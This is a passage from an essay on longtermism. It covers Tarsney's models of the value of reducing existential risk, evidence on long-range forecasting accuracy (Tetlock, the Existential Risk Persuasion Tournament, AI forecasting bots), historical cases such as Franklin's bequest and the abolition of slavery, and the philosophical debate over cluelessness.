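Tarsney's integral starts a thousand years from now, and *p* is the amount by which the project raises the chance that humanity survives until then. *v*<sub>*e*</sub> is the difference in value, per year, between having a civilisation on Earth and having none. *t*<sub>*f*</sub> is the date after which the project can no longer matter, which he sets at 500 million years, when the Sun may have made the Earth uninhabitable. The integral adds up the years up to *t*<sub>*f*</sub>, each multiplied by the chance that no nullifying event has happened yet. It comes to about 1/*r* years unless *r* is so small that the project's effects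 might last until *t*<sub>*f*</sub>.

The other model, the cubic-growth model, assumes that people eventually settle other stars:

$$EV(L) = p\int_0^{t_f}\left[v_e + v_s\,n\big((t-t_l)s\big)\right]e^{-rt}\,dt$$

Settlement begins at time *t*<sub>*l*</sub> and spreads at speed *s*, so by year *t* it has covered a distance of (*t* − *t*<sub>*l*</sub>)*s*. The function *n* gives the number of stars within that distance of Earth, and *v*<sub>*s*</sub> is the value of each settled star per year. The settled region is a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of the time since settlement began. Tarsney moves *t*<sub>*f*</sub> to 100 trillion years, when the last stars should burn out. He also slows growth once the settlers have filled the Milky Way, because stars are much sparser beyond it.

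### One million dollars

Tarsney puts numbers into the models by imagining a philanthropist with $1 million to spend on either public health in poor countries or reducing existential risk. At about $3,000 per life saved, vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives. If each life saved is worth 30 years of healthy life, the health grant would provide about 10,000 healthy years. The existential risk grant would have to do more good than that to be the better choice.

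He deliberately chooses a low value for *p*. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving those years would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the hours humanity will work in that time. So *p* is two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

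Tarsney assumes that the Earth will keep supporting about six billion healthy years of life per year, so each year is worth 600,000 health grants. In the steady-state model, the risk grant is worth 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>/*r* health grants. It is therefore worth more than one health grant only if *r* is below about 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> a year, or one nullifying event every 83 million years on average. This threshold is very demanding, and Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could push *r* above it, even without later catastrophes.

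For the cubic-growth model, he assumes that settlement begins in a thousand years, spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and supports 300 million people per star. In this model, the risk grant is worth more than the health grant if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. The table shows the risk grant's value in both models as a multiple of the health grant's.

| *r* per year | Average time between nullifying events | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles space |
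|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−2</sup> | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 100 million years | 1.2 | 449 billion |

On Earth, dividing *r* by ten makes the grant ten times as valuable, because its effects last ten times as long. With space settlement, the same change can make the grant 10,000 times as valuable, because its effects also reach a civilisation with a thousand times as many stars.

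The risk levels from Thorstad's models fall on either side of the threshold. At a permanent risk of 20% per century, *r* is about 0.0022, which is too high for the risk grant to win in either model. At 0.1% per century, *r* is about 10<sup>−5</sup>, and the grant wins by a factor of 33,200 if humanity settles space but loses by a factor of more than 800 if it doesn't.

Even when Tarsney's grant is better than the health grant, most of its value doesn't come from the extremely distant future. If *r* is 10<sup>−5</sup>, 99% of the value comes within about a million years. Tarsney suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions. This partly answers Schwitzgebel, who argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can justifiably expect an action available today to have a non-negligible good influence a billion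 or more years from now. Even if the chance of something cancelling an action's effects were only 1% per million years, those effects would have about a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years. Schwitzgebel may well be right about such distant times, but the case for Tarsney's grant doesn't depend on them. If events that far away add noticeably to its value, its earlier effects are already enough to make it better than the health grant.

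### Other inputs, and small chances

Tarsney's value for *p* is probably much too low. The first dollars spent on a neglected problem should achieve more than the last, and money spent today can prevent catastrophes that money spent in 500 years would be too late to stop. He cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That implies a *p* of at least 10<sup>−7</sup> per million dollars, five million times his figure.

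If *p* is 10<sup>−10</sup> and civilisation in the solar system becomes 100 times as valuable as today, the risk grant is the better choice even without interstellar settlement, as long as *r* is below about 0.006 a year. That limit corresponds to a 45% chance of a nullifying event each century, which is close to the most pessimistic academic estimate of present existential risk that Tarsney knows of. The case for prevention therefore doesn't strictly depend on space settlement or an extremely safe future, but without them it requires more generous assumptions about what money can do.

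Uncertainty about *r* also raises the expected value of the risk grant, for the same reason that the safest scenario dominated Shulman's estimate of humanity's life expectancy. Suppose humanity will settle space, and someone is 99.9% sure that *r* is 10<sup>−3</sup> but gives a 0.1% chance that it is 10<sup>−6</sup>. The grant's expected value is the average of its values under each *r*, weighted by probability. At 10<sup>−6</sup> the grant is worth 47 million health grants, so a 0.1% chance of that is worth 47,000. Putting the average *r*, which is almost exactly 10<sup>−3</sup>, into the model would instead make the grant worth about 0.0003 health grants.

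Tarsney makes a more cautious version of this calculation. He gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, the same chance that *r* is 10<sup>−6</sup> or lower. Those two guesses make the risk grant worth at least 47 health grants, even with his original *p*. The figure rises much further if he includes a tiny chance that future people will surround stars with computers running vast numbers of happy simulated minds. One reviewer of his paper thought the probability of such a future might be as low as 10<sup>−1000</sup>. Tarsney considers that overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle it.

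The grant now wins because of possibilities that almost certainly won't happen. It has two chances in 100 trillion of saving humanity, and in the cautious calculation nearly all its value comes from futures with a one-in-a-million probability. The chance that it saves humanity and that such a future follows is about 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup>. Some philosophers call it fanaticism to let such small chances of enormous benefits decide what to do.

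Tarsney suggests a way to measure how far a choice depends on tiny probabilities. The method ranks each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then removes a small amount of probability from both ends, increasing the amount until the other option becomes better. On pessimistic assumptions, removing 10<sup>−18</sup> or less might be enough to make the health grant better. If *p* is 10<sup>−7</sup> and the hopeful assumptions about space are each more likely than not, it might take 10<sup>−8</sup> or more. There is no agreed theory of how small a probability has to be before people may ignore it. Under Tarsney's own theory the case is borderline, though he leans towards thinking that prevention is still better.

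The worry about fanaticism comes partly from looking at a single grant. On the 80,000 Hours estimate, a group of governments spending $100 billion would have a 1% chance of preventing extinction, which few people would call negligible. The effort's very high value might still depend on an unlikely future in space. But campaigns to improve the distant future depend on it too, since better values matter most if trillions of people live by them. Fanaticism is therefore a reason to doubt longtermism in general, but it gives longtermists little reason to prefer steering to prevention.

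### Comparing survival with a reform

The steady-state formula is a quick way to compare two projects that both aim at the far future. Each project's value is roughly *p* × *v*/*r*, where *p* is the chance that it makes the intended difference, *v* is the size of that difference per year and *r* is the rate at which nullifying events occur.

Suppose one project prevents extinction, another makes civilisation 5% better, and both have the same *p*. Let *r* be 10<sup>−5</sup> for the first, about the risk humanity would face from natural dangers alone. Let it be 10<sup>−2</sup> for the second, so that the reform makes a difference for 100 years on average, as the referendums Freitas-Groff studied did. If a year of civilisation is worth 1, preventing extinction is worth *p* × 1/10<sup>−5</sup>, or 100,000*p*. The reform is worth *p* × 0.05/10<sup>−2</sup>, or 5*p*, so preventing extinction is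 worth 20,000 times as much.

If the reform lasted as long as survival, with an *r* of 10<sup>−5</sup>, it would be worth 5,000*p*, and prevention would be worth only 20 times as much. So persistence accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the size of the benefit for a factor of 20. Space settlement makes persistence even more important. With Tarsney's figures for settlement, prevention is worth about 540 billion times as much as a reform that lasts a century on average, but still only 20 times as much as one that lasts as long as survival.

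These examples use an equal *p* for simplicity, but *p* will differ between real projects. A campaign with 20 times the chance of success would match prevention if its results lasted as long. If they lasted only a century on average, it would need 20,000 times the chance.

The 5% is also arbitrary. In Forethought's illustration from the first section, a surviving future was on average only 10% as good as it could be. A reform that closed this gap would add nine times as much value per year as survival. At equal *p* and equal persistence, it would be worth nine times as much as prevention, but if it made a difference for only a century on average, prevention would be worth about 110 times as much as the reform. Someone who thinks the future will fall far short of its potential therefore has good reason to look for reforms that last, and much less reason to support ordinary ones.

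A reform of human values can last at most about as long as humanity does. Every catastrophe that would end humanity therefore counts towards the reform's *r*, along with every repeal and every rival campaign that would have won the same reform later.

Prevention has a similar weakness. Tarsney considers whether civilisation might last while its good features don't. If it kept shifting between good and terrible institutions, its average value might be close to zero, and saving it would then have a lasting effect worth very little. He doubts this, because the good and bad periods would have to cancel out almost exactly, but he thinks someone should investigate it. If the average is clearly positive, these shifts don't harm the case for prevention, but they do weaken the case for reform because they would also undo a reformer's gains.

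### If something replaces humanity

The case for treating extinction as a special kind of event assumes that no other civilisation would replace humanity. MacAskill no longer thinks this is likely. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation, since the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. This is compatible with what he and Greaves wrote in 2021, because a new civilisation would not require humanity itself to evolve again. But on these estimates, preventing extinction would mainly affect which civilisation lives here, and would have less effect on whether there is one at all.

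MacAskill suggests that replacements could make preventing extinction worth, for example, 75% less than it would otherwise be. This fits his odds of 50% for each kind of replacement, which, if the two are independent, leave a 25% chance that nobody replaces humanity. If a replacement is just as good as humanity, preventing extinction adds value only in that 25% of cases. If replacements are half as good, prevention keeps 62.5% of its value. If they are a third better than humanity, prevention is worth nothing, and if they are better still, it does harm.

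There are several reasons to think the loss would be smaller than 75%. MacAskill notes in his essay for Forethought that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten its long-term habitability, which makes a successor species less likely. (An AI that killed everyone might keep aliens away, but its own civilisation would then be the replacement.) Replacements would also take time to appear, and nobody would be living here in the meantime.

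Tarsney thinks replacements would arise at a rate of at most one per million years. In his model, if catastrophes alone give an *r* of 10<sup>−5</sup>, adding replacements at that rate raises it to 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which lowers the value of prevention by about 9% if humanity stays on Earth and by about a third if it settles space. Replacements matter more to people who expect humanity to last for hundreds of millions of years, because much of the value they hope to save comes after a successor might have arrived.

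Even with the full 75% reduction, prevention would still beat the reform that lasts a century on average by 5,000 to 1, down from 20,000 to 1, and the one that lasts as long as survival by 5 to 1, down from 20 to 1. But these figures depend on replacements being no better than humanity, and there is little evidence about that. The forum post *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* considers the extreme case in which other civilisations would use all the available space anyway. Humanity's contribution then depends entirely on whether it would use its share better than they would, and according to the post people have made little progress on that question. MacAskill suggests that people who can't tell might treat all the civilisations as equally good in expectation, which is how he reaches a reduction of about 75%. But anyone willing to judge that a human civilisation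 would be better than an alien one is already comparing the quality of distant futures, and would need a reason for refusing to compare two human ones.

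## What forecasting and history show about long-range influence

Comparing distant futures has little practical use for someone who can't predict which of them an action will bring about. Premise 3 includes the claim that people usually can't predict this, because the effects depend on too many other people's choices. Part of this claim is testable. Psychologists have spent about four decades collecting predictions about world affairs and comparing them with what happened.

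Philip Tetlock began the best-known of these projects in the 1980s and reported it in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked specialists to forecast elections, economic growth, military spending, the spread of nuclear weapons and other matters, one to 25 years ahead. Every question had a fixed set of answers, so he could calculate how well random guessing would do. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the experts did beat random guessing, contrary to what some reviewers had concluded. But the experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields, and on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they had trouble beating a rule that projected past frequencies forward.

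Tetlock was partly responsible for the gloomier reading. In *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, he wrote that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and that nobody had shown they could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser reexamined the 2005 scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Tarsney also thinks Tetlock was too pessimistic about his own data, since accuracy fell towards chance but stayed significantly above it. When the book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones had. "Long-term" mostly meant three to five years, so Tetlock's claim about ten years was largely an extrapolation.

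Tetlock's next tournament, the Good Judgment Project, mostly used questions that closed within six months, but its results still hint at how fast accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. On one measure, ordinary participants did no better than chance about a year before a question closed. "Superforecasters", the small group with the best records, did much better than chance at that point, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods.

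### Marking old predictions

A quicker way to study long-range forecasting is to find predictions from decades ago and check how accurate they were. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. They also concluded that long-term forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses. Muehlhauser isn't convinced by their model of a random guess. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, but it isn't clear what a random guess would be when someone predicts that a new kind of satellite will exist by 1995.

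In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined 761 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She could establish the outcomes of only 435 and used 423 in the statistical analysis. Forecasts at every range were more accurate than uninformed guesses, and those for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten years ahead.

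The scoring rule may partly explain this apparently good result for long-range forecasters. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. The success rate could therefore stay constant even if errors grew with the length of the forecast. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

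His own review is mostly about why old forecasts are so hard to learn from. A 1980 report predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which is easy to check against the true figure of about 6.1 billion. But a 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can judge that without deciding what counts as reliable. Most old forecasters didn't attach probabilities to their predictions, so readers can't tell how confident they were when they were wrong. Many had no reason to expect that anyone would check. And without a simple method for comparison, a forecaster who predicts only easy things will look skilled.

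A study's headline figure depends heavily on which predictions it covers and how they were scored. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that might arrive by 2000, and said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that each was very likely to do so. About 45% came true, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for predictions made in the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. The higher figure might mean that military technology is easier to predict, or that the judges were more lenient.

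### Predictions over 25 years

The best evidence comes from the long-range questions that Tetlock asked as a sideline to his main project. In 1988 he asked 13 people which of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, plus 40 about secessions and changes to national borders. Respondents spent roughly a minute on each country. The last questions resolved in 2022.

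India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock had asked about some countries in both years, so this made five positive outcomes among 42 questions at the 25-year range. Borders changed in nine of 40 cases. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasters on how well they distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. The score is the chance that the forecasters rated a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

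| Questions | Forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New nuclear powers | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes and secessions | Both groups, roughly | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists' forecasts hardly got worse over longer time horizons. On average, they gave Pakistan a 71% chance and North Korea a 72% chance of getting nuclear weapons within 25 years, while generalists gave each just over 50%. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over generalists. Tetlock and colleagues like commentator Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular but not obvious. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for. Borders change for many local reasons, and few people know the politics of Sudan, Quebec and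 Kosovo equally well. The spread of moral values over centuries looks more like border changes than nuclear proliferation.

The study refutes the claim that nobody can predict anything in world politics beyond ten years, but it doesn't support much more than that. Only three countries went nuclear, and the specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance of doing so. Tetlock and colleagues say that if every question had been as hard as Iran, the value of expertise would have fallen close to zero. They chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that this meant easy questions in a placid period of history.

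Nobody has scored a set of forecasts that spans centuries. Tarsney knows of no data set with horizons of even one century, and *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found very little public data on forecasts made more than a year ahead. In 1997 Tetlock asked about the chance of nuclear war over the next hundred years, but nobody can finish scoring the answers until 2097. So anyone who predicts how a campaign will affect people's values in the year 3000 is relying on a skill that researchers have tested over about a fortieth of that time.

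The missing data don't show that such predictions must fail, and some patterns may even be easier to predict over long periods than short ones. Treisman has found this for the effect of economic development on democracy, perhaps much as a doctor can be surer that a heavy smoker's health will eventually suffer than that it will suffer this year. But such a general tendency would operate with or without the campaign, and the campaign's backers need to know what difference they would make to it.

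### What each project has to predict

The backers of the pathogen treaty have to estimate the hazard from dangerous pathogens over the next few decades without a treaty, and judge that the treaty would lower it. The treaty can matter in the year 3000 only if later risks are low enough for humanity to last that long, but its backers needn't know what people will believe by then or how they will govern themselves.

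The backers of the values campaign also need to predict a long chain of reactions: how the first audience will respond, what those people will teach their children, whether rivals will organise against the campaign, and what later governments and religions will make of its ideas. At 25 years to a generation, there are almost forty generations between now and the year 3000.

Small doubts add up quickly in a chain like this. Suppose the effect passes through ten links, and at each one the planners are 90% sure which way people will react. If every misjudgement reverses the effect, the planners will get the final direction right only if they make an even number of mistakes. The chance of that is

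$$\frac{1+0.8^{10}}{2} \approx 55\%$$

With forty links it is barely above 50%. Prediction is probably easier in real societies, since a mistake at one link may only weaken the effect, and later people may correct the mistake. Still, planners can be right about nearly every step and have almost no idea what the final outcome will be.

The economist John Maynard Keynes correctly predicted a shorter chain of events. In 1919 he warned that the peace terms imposed on Germany would lead to resentment and another war, and readers have admired his foresight ever since. But Tetlock and colleagues doubt that even the shrewdest observer in 1919 could have foreseen the rise of the Nazi party or the policy of appeasement. They add that many critics of the peace treaty may later have supported appeasing Hitler. If so, people who had correctly identified the danger made it worse within twenty years.

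That should worry people working on prevention too, because choosing a way to reduce a danger requires conditional forecasts, which compare what will happen if someone acts with what will happen otherwise. Another commentator, Paul Poast, made this point about Iran. A government learns something from a 30% forecast that Iran will build a bomb, but it would learn much more from forecasts of how that probability would change if the government eased or tightened sanctions. Most of the forecasting record consists of unconditional questions, so it provides little evidence about whether people can tell that a treaty will work, although biologists and inspectors can test some of the steps by which a treaty is supposed to work.

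### Forecasting extinction

The more direct objection is that nobody knows the hazard either. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that forecasters in this area get slow feedback and that proxies for the outcomes that matter are hard to find. Weather forecasters learn every day whether it rained, but people who forecast human extinction have no past example to learn from, and nobody would be alive afterwards to correct a probability that was too low.

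Tetlock's questions about nuclear war show a milder form of the problem. In 1997 specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other respondents put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had, however sound their reasoning. For the chance within a hundred years, the two groups gave almost identical estimates, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help us choose between them.

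The largest attempt to forecast humanity's survival is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They estimated the chances of extinction and of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

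The participants argued for four months and were offered money to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look harder for evidence on their own side when the risk of embarrassment is decades away. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants blame the format, recalling hastily written notes, anonymous teammates, and waiting a week for a reply to a comment they had forgotten making.

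The numbers may be less reliable than they look. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had checked. The experts also weren't a neutral sample, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

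Even with this disagreement, it is easier to tell whether prevention helps than whether steering does. Suppose a project would remove a tenth of the extinction risk before 2100. It would add 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival on the superforecasters' median, and 0.6 on the experts' median. The sixfold difference matters to a foundation with other uses for its money, but both groups would agree that the project helps. With the chain of ten links, the planners couldn't be confident that their project would help at all.

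Choosing among dangers is harder. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that superforecasters thought extinction by nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen. Ord guesses that engineered pandemics are about thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction, which may explain part of the gap. A foundation that wanted to spend its money on the larger danger would have to decide whose estimates to believe, and the tournament's participants didn't settle such questions among themselves.

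### Does a good short-term record help?

The organisers hoped that short-term accuracy would eventually show whose long-term estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50.

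The experts were more worried about AI, and they had been less wrong on the AI questions. But across all the resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100. More results will come in 2030 and may be more informative.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals, and may have beaten the no-change rule. These rules work well for slow-moving subjects and rare events, but they are no use for existential risk, because predicting no change means giving extinction a probability of zero every year, which looks accurate until the year extinction happens.

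AI systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers the institute's benchmark for comparing the two. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

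These contests are about the near future. In a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, all 297 scored questions resolved between January and May. One was about how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the next task is to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions, starting with conditional ones. He points out that a forecast from a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

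Cheap forecasts should help prevention first. The foundation's staff could ask hundreds of questions about laboratory accidents, treaty votes and inspections, then see within months which forecasts were reliable. If AI systems become good at conditional questions, the staff could also compare versions of the treaty before funding one. Backers of the values campaign could use the same systems to predict next year's opinion polls, but they could not check a prediction about the year 3000 against results. An AI system's record of forecasting car deliveries is no better a substitute for that check than a human's.

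### Franklin's two hundred years

Some historical attempts at influence are old enough that we can see their results centuries later, although nobody attached probabilities to them. Tarsney finds it hard to think of people who successfully predicted the far future, let alone the distant effects of their own actions. He suggests that founders of family fortunes are a possible exception, since they may predict their effects on their heirs better than chance. Benjamin Franklin tried something similar for two cities.

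Franklin died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, for loans at 5% interest to young married tradesmen who had completed an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. At the end of that second century, he expected each fund to hold £4,061,000, which the city and the state would share.

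Both funds lasted two hundred years. In 1990 Boston's held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's more than $2 million. Proceeds from the first century of Boston's fund had also helped establish a technical college. Franklin had hoped each fund would reach about $18 million at the exchange rate of his time, and prices had risen many times over since then. The loans dwindled during the nineteenth century because factories were replacing the apprenticeships that borrowers needed to qualify. Franklin had also suggested that Philadelphia use its first payout to pipe in water from a nearby creek, but the city opened a waterworks in 1801, almost ninety years before the money was due.

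So Franklin intended a lasting benefit and achieved one. He correctly expected that the two cities would still exist and that invested money would grow, but he misjudged what young tradesmen would need and what Philadelphia's water supply would require. The plan still did some good because later trustees could put the money to uses he hadn't thought of.

Franklin's bequest is famous because it worked. Nobody has a list of the other bequests of 1790, including those that trustees stole, courts broke up or inflation eroded, so two surviving funds are very weak evidence of how likely a new one is to survive. Freitas-Groff's study of referendums avoids this problem because it includes the measures that lost. There is no comparable study of plans for later centuries.

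### The abolition of slavery

The campaign against slavery is probably the best candidate for a deliberate attempt to change values that worked and lasted. Two months before he died, Franklin signed a petition asking Congress to act against slavery. Congress declined, and slavery remained legal in parts of the United States until 1865. In Britain, campaigners formed a national committee against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. Almost every government has since made slavery illegal, though forced labour persists.

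The importance of British abolition for longtermists depends on what would have happened without the campaigners. In his 1944 book *Capitalism and Slavery*, the historian Eric Williams linked abolition to the economic decline of Britain's Caribbean colonies and the rise of industry. If he was right, the campaigners may only have sped up a change that was coming anyway. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* in 1977 that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. The British government also had to promise slave owners £20 million in compensation in 1833, about 40% of its annual spending, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that slavery was already ending on its own.

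Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many people had long disliked slavery without organising against it, and that the political crisis around American independence turned that dislike into a movement. MacAskill draws on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and argues that abolition was far from inevitable. There is still reason to expect that it would have come eventually, since enslaved people had every motive to resist, and in Haiti they overthrew slavery themselves. But slavery had survived such resistance for thousands of years, and Napoleon restored it in French colonies in 1802, eight years after France had abolished it.

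There seems to be a strong case that abolition could have happened at a different time, but a weaker one that it might never have happened. Even a fifty-year delay would have meant millions more people living in slavery, so the campaigners' achievement was enormous even if they only hastened abolition. But if another movement would have succeeded by 1900, which historians can't test, the campaigners' effect on the year 3000 could be close to nothing.

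The campaigners chose a target in their own time, the ships that carried enslaved people across the Atlantic, and weren't working from a forecast about distant centuries. Many of them expected that planters who could no longer buy replacements would have to treat people better, and that slavery would gradually die out. It didn't, and by 1823 they had to organise a second campaign against slavery itself. Ending the trade was good, as they believed, but they misjudged how planters would react over just sixteen years. Their success is good evidence that people can improve the future by fixing a present wrong, but weaker evidence that people can plan the values of a later age.

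### Lasting effects that nobody planned

Economists have looked for traces of much older events in modern data. In a 2008 paper, Nathan Nunn found that the African countries from which traders had taken the most slaves were poorer on average at the end of the twentieth century. In 2010, Melissa Dell studied the *mita*, a system under which Spanish colonial rulers forced people from certain districts of Peru and Bolivia to work in mines between 1573 and 1812. She compared places on either side of the old boundary and estimated that household consumption was still about 25% lower inside it.

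If findings like these are right, the effects of human choices can last for centuries without anyone deliberately maintaining them. That counts against the idea that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, but it doesn't show that anyone can use such effects to steer the distant future. The Spanish, who wanted silver, and the traders, who wanted money, weren't trying to make people poor two or three hundred years later, and there is no reason to think they could have predicted it.

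The findings may also be weaker than they look. In his 2019 paper *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, the economist Morgan Kelly pointed out that neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, such as climate, soil and trade. A hundred neighbouring districts therefore provide much less independent information than a hundred unrelated ones, and researchers who don't allow for this can find strong links between past and present by chance. Kelly took 27 studies from leading journals and replaced their main historical variable with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. The random patterns often explained the modern outcomes better than the real history.

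Kelly's result makes the published evidence a poor guide to how often effects last, though it affects some studies more than others and doesn't mean that the past has no lasting effects. Economists' choice of subjects makes the evidence a worse guide still, because they are more likely to study a colonial boundary that still shows up on a map of poverty than one of the many that no longer do.

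## Whether we can tell help from harm

The British abolitionists misjudged the planters, but they were right that ending the slave trade was good. People working to prevent extinction hope to be in a similar position. They may be unsure which measures will work, but according to premise 4 they can at least tell that success would be good. Some philosophers doubt even this, because an action's effects continue long after anyone can follow them, and the later effects may outweigh the earlier ones.

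*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells a story about Johann Kühberger, who pulled a boy out of the Danube and later said the boy was Adolf Hitler. If the story is true, a brave and kind act helped make the deaths of millions possible, and nobody could have known it at the time.

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are clueless about nearly every choice, meaning that we have no adequate basis for judging whether its total effects are good or bad. If we judge actions by their consequences, he reasoned, then all the consequences count, but we can foresee only the first few.

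### Ignorance that cancels out

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves considers someone who helps an old woman across the road. Like the delayed bus, this changes who is born later. Greaves rejects the idea that the unforeseen good and bad effects will roughly cancel out. The imbalance between them tends to grow as they accumulate. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether each step goes left or right will be, on average, about 8 steps from the start after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. Nobody can be much more than 50% sure that helping the woman will turn out for the best.

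But the unforeseen effects do cancel in expectation. For every way that helping the old woman could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible way that walking past her could. If each choice has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a dictator who would kill ten million people, each causes 0.01 expected deaths. These cancel, so the only remaining difference is the help to the old woman. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

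Lenman objected that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can contradict itself. If all we know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be a half (red or not red), but also a tenth (if we list ten colours). Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but replies that some narrower version must be right, since doctors rely on one whenever they interpret a medical trial. It seems safe to use such a version in the dictator stories because they are identical except for one swapped detail. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, but if so, the objection applies as much to ordinary kindness as to longtermism.

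### Reasons on both sides

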